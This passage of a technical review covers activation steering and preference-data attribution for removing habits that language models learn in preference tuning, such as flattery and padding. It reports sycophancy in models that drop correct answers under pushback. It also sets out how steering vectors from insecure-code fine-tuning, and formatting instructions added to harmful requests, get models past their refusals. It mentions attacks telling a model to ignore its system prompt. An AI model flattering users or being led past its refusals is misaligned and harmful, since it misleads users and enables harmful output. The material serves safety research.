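A vector that reduces agreement may also stop a model from agreeing with true statements. Buchan (*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, 2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by having a simulated user take each side of a topic. On some topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took. Buchan then subtracted the difference between the model's activations when agreeing and when disagreeing. This reduced agreement with both sides by 89%, and agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

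The vector was fairly selective, but some of the agreement it removed was warranted. Buchan found that warranted and unwarranted agreement occupied largely separate parts of the hidden-state space, yet the vector overlapped equally with both. This is unsurprising, because the vector was built by contrasting all agreement with all disagreement. Contrasting unwarranted with warranted agreement might produce a better vector.

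Sycophancy under pushback may be harder to steer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user challenged it, and used directions from probes to steer the model. The probes detected sycophancy in the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. But according to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), steering worked only at a few attention heads in the middle layers.

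*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports a negative result and argues that contrast sets of the usual size need a check for overfitting. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can separate a few hundred examples perfectly by chance. The result matters for preference tuning because capitulation, or giving in to pushback, is the form of sycophancy that Blank and colleagues saw rise during OLMo 3's DPO stage. Successful steering on stated opinions doesn't show that steering would reverse that increase.

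### Using the shift between two checkpoints

A developer with the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning could compute a steering vector by comparing the two models' hidden states on the same text, instead of using contrasting replies. Raina and colleagues' mean shift is such a vector, and subtracting it weakened everything the model had learned from DPO.

The weaker of Xiao and Aranguri's two vectors for harmful compliance was a hybrid. It subtracts the reference model's state on an old reply $r_0$ from the tuned model's state on a new reply $r_1$. Writing $a$ for the average hidden state, the result splits into two parts:

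$$a_{\text{tuned}}(r_1) - a_{\text{ref}}(r_0) = \big[a_{\text{ref}}(r_1) - a_{\text{ref}}(r_0)\big] + \big[a_{\text{tuned}}(r_1) - a_{\text{ref}}(r_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is a plain contrast between two replies. The second is the shift between the models, which includes whatever else tuning changed. The hybrid was almost parallel to the plain contrast, so the contrast evidently dominated. For a single habit, the shift between models seems to add little to the contrast between replies.

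### Averaging over preference pairs

*Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) introduces PALRS, a method that builds a steering vector from the contrasting replies already in a preference dataset. PALRS takes 100 preference pairs and subtracts the average hidden state for rejected replies from the average for chosen ones, at several layers and token positions. It then picks the resulting vector that has the largest dot product with the average chosen state, rescales it to that state's length and adds it to the model's hidden states during generation.

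One steering vector was built from maths preferences and another from coding preferences. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the vector that matches each test.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34% → 41% | 38% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62% → 70% | 60% → 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% → 82% | 78% → 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% → 53% | 15% → 23% |
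| OLMo 2 7B | 75% → 77% | 52% → 60% |

Scores on five other benchmarks barely changed, except in Llama-3.2-3B, where the maths vector lowered them by about 3% on average. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the tests used a reduced set of questions and the table gives results for the best configuration from a search. The rule for picking a vector is also odd, since it favours directions in which the hidden states already point, whether or not those directions separate good replies from bad ones.

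On the same 100 pairs, PALRS beat DPO in all five models on both tests and took about a tenth of the time. For Llama-3.2-3B, building the maths vector took 31 seconds and DPO took 300. But 100 pairs is very little data for DPO. Even with about 3,000 pairs, Zheng and colleagues' model had hardly changed from its SFT checkpoint.

Too much steering undid the benefit. Every model got worse when the coefficient reached 1, where the added vector is as long as the average chosen state. Mistral and the smallest Llama were already getting worse at 0.4 to 0.6.

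La Cava and Tagarelli steered towards what annotators preferred, and did not test padding or flattery. Subtracting a vector like theirs from a DPO model's activations would weaken good habits along with bad ones, because an average over ordinary preference pairs includes everything the labels rewarded. To target one unwanted habit, a developer would need pairs that differ mainly in that habit, such as the matched pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote to test for bias.

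### Training the vector on preference pairs

An average over replies that someone else wrote might not make the model write such replies itself. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) raises this objection and proposes bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which freezes the weights and trains only the vector with a version of the DPO loss. For a flattering reply $y_f$ and a candid reply $y_c$, the loss is

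$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\alpha v}(y_f \mid x)}{p(y_f \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\alpha v}(y_c \mid x)}{p(y_c \mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

where $p$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\alpha v}$ is the model with $\alpha v$ added to its hidden states. Each training step draws α at random between −1 and 1. A positive α rewards the vector for making flattery likelier, and a negative α rewards it for making candour likelier, so the finished vector works in both directions.

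Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed this recipe in several ways and called the result reference-free preference steering (RePS). It drops the comparison with the ordinary model, divides each log-probability by the reply's length and gives extra weight to the reply the ordinary model finds less likely. It also trains the two directions differently. In the positive direction it adds the vector, and in the negative direction it uses a one-sided projection:

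$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\; h \cdot v)}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

This removes the vector only from states that point towards it. In the two-dimensional example, it would change both replies but not the maths answer or any state with a negative score.

The vectors were trained on 72 pairs per concept, for hundreds of concepts such as words related to apple trees. A judge model scored the outputs on the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the total is the harmonic mean of these three scores, from 0 to 2. Each cell in the table shows two totals, the first for adding a concept and the second for suppressing one when the prompt was written to evoke it.

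| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.70 / 1.40 | 1.08 / 1.45 | 1.49 / 1.30 | 1.55 / 1.26 |
| RePS vector | 0.76 / 1.21 | 0.89 / 1.10 | 1.23 / 1.04 | 1.27 / 1.03 |
| Vector trained to imitate replies with the concept | 0.66 / 1.21 | 0.79 / 1.15 | 1.22 / 0.91 | 1.23 / 0.94 |
| Average difference | 0.30 / – | 0.32 / – | – | – |
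| BiPO vector | 0.20 / – | 0.22 / – | – | – |

The trained RePS vectors scored more than twice as high as average differences, so a developer with good pairs and some computing time should probably train the vector. This result doesn't contradict Im and Li's proof, which concerns distances between hidden states, not the text the model writes.

BiPO's low scores may matter less for correcting a learned habit. Wu and colleagues suspect that it fails because its loss keeps the model close to its usual behaviour, while these tests require strange replies, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question. Candid replies are ordinary, so staying close to usual behaviour could even help.

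For suppression, the best method on all four models was an instruction to avoid the concept, so it makes sense to try a line in the system prompt before building a vector. The vector has an advantage when users work against the instruction. A separate test used 20 rules and attacks that told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.73, compared with 0.28 for an instruction placed before the user's message and 0.14 for one placed after it. Few users will try to make an assistant pad its answers again, so this advantage matters more for toxicity than for style.

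### Sparse features and the influence of style

Nobody can tell from a list of several thousand numbers what a steering vector will change. A sparse autoencoder makes hidden states easier to interpret. It is a small network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few active features, chosen from a dictionary of tens of thousands:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

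Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in hidden-state space. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as computer code, list formatting or flattery, and an automated system can label each one. A developer can weaken a feature by subtracting a multiple of its column from the hidden state.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used such features to examine what preference optimisation rewards. They froze instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and trained a small adapter that reads the hidden state at one layer and sets how much to raise or lower each feature. They trained it on UltraFeedback with the SimPO loss, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. They then switched off the adapter's control over either style features,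 such as those for punctuation and formatting, or alignment features, such as those for honesty and safety.

| Condition | Preference loss, Gemma-2-2B | Preference loss, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Adapter without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Adapter without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Adapter without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

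Removing the style features eliminated 58% of the smaller model's improvement in preference loss, while removing the alignment features eliminated 1%. In the larger model the figures were 21% and 6%, even though it had fewer style features than alignment features. So a model can achieve a large part of what these preference labels reward by changing presentation.

This is better evidence about the loss than about a normal preference-tuned model, because the adapter made both models nearly unusable. The larger model's GSM8K score fell from 76% to zero, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Full SimPO training of the same model left its GSM8K score at 78%, so that training must have reduced the loss in a different way. Also, a language model sorted the features into categories from their labels, and its choices agreed only moderately with human judgment.

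Ferrao and colleagues next trained new adapters that could not alter style features. TruthfulQA scores improved by 4 points in the smaller model and by less than 1 in the larger. The larger model's GSM8K score recovered to 19% and its win rate to 5.6%, but the smaller model's GSM8K score fell from 7% to 2%. The features labelled as style in the smaller model apparently affect more than style, so a developer who subtracts a formatting feature can't assume that only formatting will change.

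Features have so far been better for diagnosis than for control. On the concept-adding benchmark that Wu and colleagues used, steering with single sparse features scored 0.18 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.19 for Gemma-2-9B, lower than even steering with the average difference. *YaPO* (2026) trains a sparse vector in feature space on preference pairs, aiming to combine the strengths of both approaches, and reports more stable steering than with dense vectors.

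### Steering only where it is needed

A fixed vector also shifts the hidden states of replies that were already candid, so varying the strength with the input should do less harm. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, MERA, in which a probe predicts the size of the model's error. MERA steers in proportion to that prediction and does nothing when it is below a threshold.

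Their own method, IDS, models the range of hidden states that normally accompany the desired behaviour. At each token it applies the strongest push that keeps the state within that range:

$$\alpha = \max\{\alpha : d(h + \alpha v) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $v$ points towards the desired behaviour, $d$ is the distance from the centre of the desired states, scaled by their spread in each direction, and ε is a limit on $d$ that 95% of those states meet. If no push can bring the state within this limit, IDS uses the push that brings it closest.

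Suppose that in the two-dimensional example this range runs from −1 to 4 along the flattery vector. IDS would move a flattering state from 6.6 to −1 and the maths answer from 0 to −1, whereas the fixed vector would move the maths answer to −5. IDS therefore disturbs unrelated text much less, but it still moves every state to the far edge of the candid range. Stopping at the near edge, 4, would leave the maths answer and the candid reply unchanged.

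Across six models and seven datasets, IDS averaged 0.38 on an index of steering success, compared with 0.32 for MERA and 0.20 for the better of two fixed strengths. It beat the fixed strengths on average in every model. Vogels and colleagues report that text steered with IDS stayed coherent. Their tests covered behaviours such as hallucination and short-sighted choices, but not flattery.

Methods like these assume that a state's position along the vector indicates both whether steering is needed and whether it will work. Hundia and colleagues tested the second assumption and found that position predicted whether steering worked on individual multiple-choice questions when the two groups separated well, but predicted it inconsistently for open-ended replies. Since flattery and padding occur in open-ended replies, a developer should test a conditional method on them before trusting it.

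Later layers can partly restore what steering removed, a weakness that feedback control addresses. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap between the average desired state and the average steered state as an error that passes from layer to layer. Suppose steering removes half the gap at each layer and the layer then adds back 1 unit. The gap settles at 2, because steering halves it to 1 and the layer brings it back to 2. Stronger steering shrinks the remaining gap but makes the states more likely to oscillate.

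Their remedy comes from industrial controllers. With $r_k$ as the gap at layer $k$, the vector for that layer becomes

$$u_k = K_p r_k + K_i \sum_{j \le k} r_j + K_d\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

The sum keeps growing while any gap remains, so it eventually cancels the constant part. The last term reduces overshooting. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap settled above zero with the first term alone and close to zero with all three. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than existing steering methods on tasks that include reducing toxicity. But the gaps are averages over a training set, so the vectors still don't depend on the individual prompt. The method corrects more completely than a fixed vector does, but it doesn't improve the choice of when to apply the correction.

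Context-conditioned steering can vary the direction of the change to the activations as well as its strength. In MetaSteer, Jafari and colleagues use DPO to train low-rank adapters on the attention matrices, with preference pairs that cover many concepts. The model receives the desired concept along with the instruction. The adapters are fixed after training, but their effect on the hidden states depends on the surrounding text, so they can affect a reply that needs changing differently from one that doesn't.

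On the same kind of concept-adding test, MetaSteer beat prompting in all six models, scoring 1.59 against 1.53 in Qwen3-4B and 1.62 against 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B. It also handled concepts that were not in its training data, so a developer would not need a new vector for each habit. However, instruction following was slightly worse in five of the six models, and MetaSteer needs a training run that a simple vector doesn't. The benchmarks all test adding something, such as a topic, a language or a personality trait, so they don't show whether the adapters could remove a habit the model had already learned from preference tuning.

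## Side effects of activation steering

Subtracting a flattery vector $v$ from a model's hidden states can also change other things that later layers compute from those states. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse depends on the dot product of the state with some direction $r$. Adding $\alpha v$ changes that dot product by $\alpha\, r \cdot v$, which is zero only if $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal. In the two-number example, where $v$ was (3, 4), subtracting $v$ lowers the dot product with $r = (0, 1)$ by 4 for every token of every prompt.

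As with contrastive weight edits, the vector also includes any other differences between the two sets of replies, such as length or warmth. A large enough shift moves the hidden states outside the range the later layers were trained on, so the quality of the text may deteriorate.

### A map of 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They built average-difference vectors for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact and generated replies to 96 prompts at five strengths in that range. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.

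A typical steering vector had a statistically significant effect on 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own, or 33% to 50% of those tested. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so these effects come from the particular vectors and not from disturbing the model in general. The scores themselves are less certain, because blind human ratings reproduced the judge model's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours, although a second judge model gave scores close to the first's.

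About 64% of the variation followed a single axis, from terse replies to elaborate ones. A vector that shortens replies to reduce padding will therefore probably also reduce the model's initiative and the depth of its explanations. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so adjusting for length would not remove most of them.

Researchers often try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity between two vectors. In these experiments, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement of it explained 23%. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, it cannot capture the asymmetry of side effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite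 signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

Vectors that point in different directions can also work through the same parts of a model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, built refusal vectors by three methods. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of internal connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%. They could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect on refusal. This might also reduce the vector's side effects, if the discarded entries were causing them.

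Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a shift travels through the network. They used fewer than 2,100 unsteered replies per model to fit a matrix $W$, which maps hidden states at the steering layer to states four or five layers later, and a probe $r_j$, which detects behaviour $j$ in those later states. The predicted side effect of vector $v_i$ is $\langle W v_i, r_j \rangle$. Among the 10% of effects with the largest predictions, this method gave the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It predicted the size of effects less well than a baseline based only on which behaviours are easily disturbed, so it is best used for choosing which side effects to test.

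### What strength does to the next token

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the effect of the steering strength $\alpha$ in a simplified model. The model assigns each context $c$ a vector $h$, computes the logits as $Wh$, and has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Each token and each context belongs to one concept. The steering vector is the average $h$ over a set $P$ of contexts that show the target concept, minus the average $h$ over an equally large set $N$ of contexts that do not.

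In this model the logits equal the log-probabilities, up to a constant for each context. Adding $\alpha v$ therefore changes the logit of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, plus a constant that all tokens share, where

$$M(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in P} \log p(z \mid c) - \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in N} \log p(z \mid c)$$

The steered probabilities are then

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) \propto p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

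This has the same form as the optimal policy in preference tuning, with $M$ in place of the reward and $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(z \mid c) = M(z) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$$

so a token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the current average. That average rises with $\alpha$. Most tokens therefore gain up to some strength and then lose, while those with the highest $M$ keep gaining.

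Suppose a developer steers a model towards candour as it completes the sentence "Your draft is…". Let $M$ be 2 for "weak", 1 for "uneven", 0 for "good" and −2 for "brilliant".

| α | weak | uneven | good | brilliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 39% | 38% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 46% | 27% | 3% |
| 2 | 55% | 37% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 91% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

At α = 1 the model flatters very little and still varies its verdict, but at α = 4 it calls nearly every draft weak. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those of tokens within it. This suggests a useful range in which the target tokens have gained probability but the distribution has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. The peaks depend on the context, so the best strength differs between prompts.

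They also show that the average loss on the training data grows as $\alpha^2$ for small $\alpha$, while the shift in log-odds grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Halving the strength therefore halves the shift but reduces the added loss to a quarter. Their conclusion that steering necessarily degrades overall performance doesn't imply that users get worse answers. They measure performance by the fit to data that the model already fits perfectly, so any change has to count as a loss.

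Real transformers rescale the hidden state before computing the logits, so at very large steering strengths the output depends only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. In eleven language models, the researchers observed the predicted rise and fall of individual tokens and the U-shaped loss around α = 0. The target concept's frequency in the generated text mostly followed an S-curve, except where punctuation dominated the text. The researchers suggest finding the largest strength at which the text has not degenerated, then choosing the most effective strength below it that keeps the loss within a fixed limit.

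### Preference and utility as strength grows

A steered model can seem less flattering because it prefers candour or because it has stopped making sense. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the two separately. For each question they take a matched pair of answers, $A_p$ with the target concept and $A_n$ without it, and compute

$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P(A_p) + P(A_n)}{1 - P(A_p) - P(A_n)}$$

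Preference rises if the model shifts from one answer to the other, and utility falls if both become unlikely. This definition of utility is strict, because a model that switched to a third, equally good answer would also score lower.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose almost linearly with the strength $m$, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near $m = 0$ and fell on both sides before it too levelled off. Xu and colleagues explain both curves with a validity factor $D$, which shrinks as steering takes the hidden states away from the region where they normally lie:

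$$\text{preference} \approx (am + b)\,D(m) + c, \qquad \text{utility} \approx u\,D(m) + w$$

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

The constants $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ take separate values for positive and negative $m$. With $a = 2$, $u = 3$, $L = 4$, $p = 1$ and the other constants at zero, raising $m$ from 1 to 2 increases preference from 1.6 to 2.0 but lowers utility from 2.4 to 1.5. Increasing the steering further, to $m = 4$, lowers preference back to 1.6 and utility to 0.6.

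The curves fitted the data closely, with an average R² of 0.94 to 0.99 for preference and 0.98 to 0.99 for utility. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and could fit many smooth curves, so the close fit is only weak evidence that leaving the familiar region causes the damage.

The same shapes appeared when the researchers scaled weight updates and low-rank adapters, so switching from steering to weight editing does not avoid the trade-off. Better training can reduce it. Their method, SPLIT, trains a vector to widen the preference gap while keeping both answers likely. On the concept-adding benchmark from the previous section, SPLIT's total score in Gemma was 1.65, compared with 1.56 for RePS and 1.06 for the average difference. In Qwen, SPLIT and RePS scored nearly the same.

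### Vectors that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model without the fine-tuning.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on just the programming requests. Each layer's steering vector was the average difference between the two versions' hidden states at that layer. They added three times this vector to the original model at two to four middle layers, while it processed the prompt and for the next three generation steps. They tested with StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, which each contain about 300 harmful requests. Each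 cell gives, for each set, the share of replies that judge models rated both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% / 0% | 12% / 22% | 18% / 27% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% / 0% | 13% / 26% | 20% / 40% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% / 0% | 20% / 29% | 23% / 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2% / 4% | 22% / 33% | 58% / 62% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3% / 3% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 15% |
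| Llama3.1-8B | 2% / 4% | 1% / 8% | 20% / 34% |

In every model, the vector did more damage than the fine-tuning it came from. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests in Qwen3.5-27B. These results show that the vectors weaken refusal across many subjects, but they provide less evidence of a general change of character, because a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open questions.

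The effect depended heavily on how the researchers built and applied the vector. A vector from fine-tuning on secure code produced no harmful replies, although the secure-code model produced them for 10% and 15% of requests. The researchers didn't equalise the lengths of the secure and insecure vectors, so the secure one may have been weaker. Restricting the insecure vector to one principal direction also eliminated the effect on StrongREJECT, while using ten directions gave a rate of 13%. In the 27-billion-parameter model, steering only layers 24 and 25 instead of layers 22 to 25 reduced the rate to 0.3%. Small differences in these figures mean little, because the standard setting gave 23% in one experiment and 34% in another.

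Steering vectors for ordinary traits can also weaken refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering some behaviours raised the success rate of simple jailbreak prompts by up to 57%, and steering others lowered it by up to 50%. The paper links these changes to the vectors' overlap with the model's refusal direction, and reports that removing the overlap made the changes smaller.

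That remedy appears to be partial at best. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested vectors for three traits under seven jailbreak conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the average success rate from 1.5% to 12.5%, and removing the refusal direction from the vectors lowered it only to 10.8%. They then trained a unit vector $\hat r$ to find the harmful part of each steering vector and subtracted it:

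$$v^* = v - (\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r$$

The training restores refusals of harmful requests while limiting how much of the steering effect is lost and how often the model refuses harmless requests. It brought Llama's rate down to 2.3%. The three models kept 88% to 113% of the intended steering effect on average. Both limits were necessary. Without them, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points in one Llama test.

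Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, so low similarity does not show that a vector is safe. Reversing a vector also does not reliably reverse its side effects. In Li and Kasneci's experiments, subtracting the vectors usually made jailbreaks less successful in Qwen models, but both adding and subtracting them often made jailbreaks more successful in Llama.

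### Truthfulness, bias and social behaviour

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) looked for damage across a wider range of safety topics. The researchers used five methods to suppress refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce demographic bias in three models, then tested the models on 18 datasets. They measured side effects as the root-mean-square change in scores on everything they were not trying to change.

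Steering barely affected reasoning, with average changes below 2 points. Social behaviours (including sycophancy) and moral and political judgments changed the most, by more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in the other models. In the worst case, a social-behaviour score fell by 76%. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination shifted political views by up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another. Suppressing refusals disrupted nearly all other behaviours, including truthfulness. In Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing one form of bias could worsen another.

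Siu and colleagues steered models to correct behaviours other than sycophancy, so their results show how easily such corrections affect it. A developer who steers a model to hallucinate less should check whether it has become more sycophantic. Researchers often use maths and science benchmarks to show that a correction did no harm, but these benchmarks are poor at detecting this kind of damage.

Two precautions reduced side effects. The first, part of the standard procedure, was to reject any combination of layer and steering strength that gave an average KL divergence from the unsteered model above 0.1 on harmless instructions. Dropping this filter often more than doubled the side effects. The second was to steer only when the prompt's hidden state resembled a set of calibration examples. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of the filtered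 version. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary prompts, so the steering switched on when it should not have.

### The same vector on different prompts

A steering vector with a good average effect can still fail on many individual prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven prompt formats. Every format produced the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between test examples and was often reversed.

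*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences within the contrasting pairs pointed the same way, and when the two groups of states separated well along the vector. A developer can compute both measures before steering. In the two-number example, both pairs differed by (3, 4). If the second pair had differed by (4, −3) instead, the average would have been (3.5, 0.5), with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to either difference. Different prompt formats produced vectors in different directions, but these vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer.

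Braun concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple a description of a behaviour. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction could produce or suppress refusals learned in safety training. When the model was instructed to decline everything, even five directions did not control its refusals reliably, and vectors built from harmful requests did not fully cover them. Removing three or more directions began to make Qwen2.5-3B incoherent. Forms of sycophancy could differ from one another as these two kinds of refusal do.

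*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes failures and reversals to curvature. To second order, steering changes the loss on the desired reply by

$$\alpha\, g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^{\top} H v$$

where $g$ and $H$ hold the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the hidden state. A helpful vector makes the first term negative. If the loss curves sharply upwards along $v$, the second term soon outweighs it and the vector starts to hurt. Both terms depend on the prompt, so a strength that helps with one prompt can backfire on another.

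### Tests to run before using a vector

A developer should compare the steering vector with several random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and strengths. Ong and colleagues found that random vectors had almost no effect, but Kelkar and colleagues found that they reduced sycophancy in Qwen 3 32B. The comparison therefore has to use the model the developer plans to correct.

The test set should include behaviours that were not used to build the vector or choose its strength. For a vector meant to reduce flattery, these might include warmth, initiative, agreement with true statements, and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Results for individual prompts matter as well as averages, because an average can hide prompts on which the vector backfires.

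Testing only one or two steering strengths can miss a serious problem. When Cao and colleagues steered layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful replies was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 9% at 2, 37% at 2.5, 13% at 3 and zero at 5, where only 4 of the 313 replies were coherent. A developer who tested only strengths 1 and 5, and did not measure coherence, would have concluded that the vector was safe.

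## Finding the preference pairs behind a behaviour and flipping them

Weight edits, decoding methods and steering vectors don't change the training data. A developer who has the preference pairs can instead look for the ones that caused an unwanted behaviour, delete or flip them, and run DPO again. This is retraining, but its results provide a standard for judging the methods that avoid it.

Xiao and Aranguri ran the most detailed test of this kind, on OLMo 2 7B. The SFT version refuses to write something hurtful to say to one's parents. The DPO version also refuses, but it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Asking for formal English or only exclamation marks has a similar effect.

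To measure this, the researchers took 120 such prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and sampled 100 replies to each. GPT-5-mini scored every reply for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as harmful. The rate of harmful replies was near zero for the SFT model and 7.63% for the DPO model. It reached 25% in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Safety tests that present harmful requests without extra instructions would miss the problem.

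### Comparing a behaviour with each pair

The method represents both the change in behaviour and each preference pair as a difference between hidden states. Let $\bar a(x,y)$ be the SFT model's average hidden state over the tokens of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. If the SFT model answers a prompt with $r_0$ and the DPO model answers it with $r_1$, then

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(x, r_1) - \bar a(x, r_0), \qquad v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(x', y_w) - \bar a(x', y_l)$$

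where $x'$ is the pair's own prompt. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. DPO pushes the model towards chosen replies and away from rejected ones, so a pair with a high score should push it towards the new behaviour.

Suppose each state has two numbers and the behaviour vector is (2, 1). A pair with the difference (4, 2) scores 1, a pair with (−1, 2) scores 0, and a pair with (−2, −1) scores −1, which means that training on it teaches the model the opposite behaviour. A pair with the difference (0.2, 0.1) also scores 1, even though its two replies are nearly the same, so the score doesn't measure how strongly a pair affects the model.

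To build a vector for harmful compliance, the researchers had another language model, Grok 4.1, write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled replies from both checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction, and kept the 150 prompts that drew a harmful reply only from the DPO model and only with the instruction. They then averaged the 150 behaviour vectors at layer 20, where steering worked well. Adding the averaged vector to the SFT model's hidden states induced the behaviour. It hardly changed replies to harmful requests without a formatting instruction, so it seems specific to this behaviour rather than to harmfulness in general.

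### Finding behaviours nobody had specified

The researchers found this behaviour without looking for it, by computing the cosine similarity between several hundred random user prompts and several hundred random preference pairs, this time using the hidden states of all layers. They arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair, and ran a clustering algorithm that puts similar rows and similar columns next to each other. A block of high values marks a group of prompts whose replies changed in the direction that a group of pairs encourages.

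A person still has to read the examples in each block and decide what they have in common. One block linked section headings to bold type. In a separate check on 500 prompts, the DPO model used about six bold markers per reply and the SFT model about one. Another block linked short greetings to wordier answers. A further test confirmed this, with replies averaging about 34 tokens from the DPO model and 20 from the SFT model. A third block contained harmful requests that only the DPO model fulfilled, and in its training pairs the chosen reply complied and the rejected reply refused. The same groups appeared in other random samples.

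The method found a group of harmful role-play prompts when applied to OLMo 3 7B. The SFT model gave harmful replies to these prompts 39% of the time, and the DPO model did so 70% of the time. The researchers did not retrain OLMo 3 to check which preference pairs caused the increase.

### Deleting and flipping up to 30,000 pairs

For OLMo 2, they ranked all 378,341 pairs, deleted or flipped the top-ranked ones, and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They compared ranking by the activation vector with random selection and two other ranking methods. One used gradients, and the other had a language model rate each reply's toxicity and ranked pairs by the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful replies after retraining; the original DPO model's was 7.63%.

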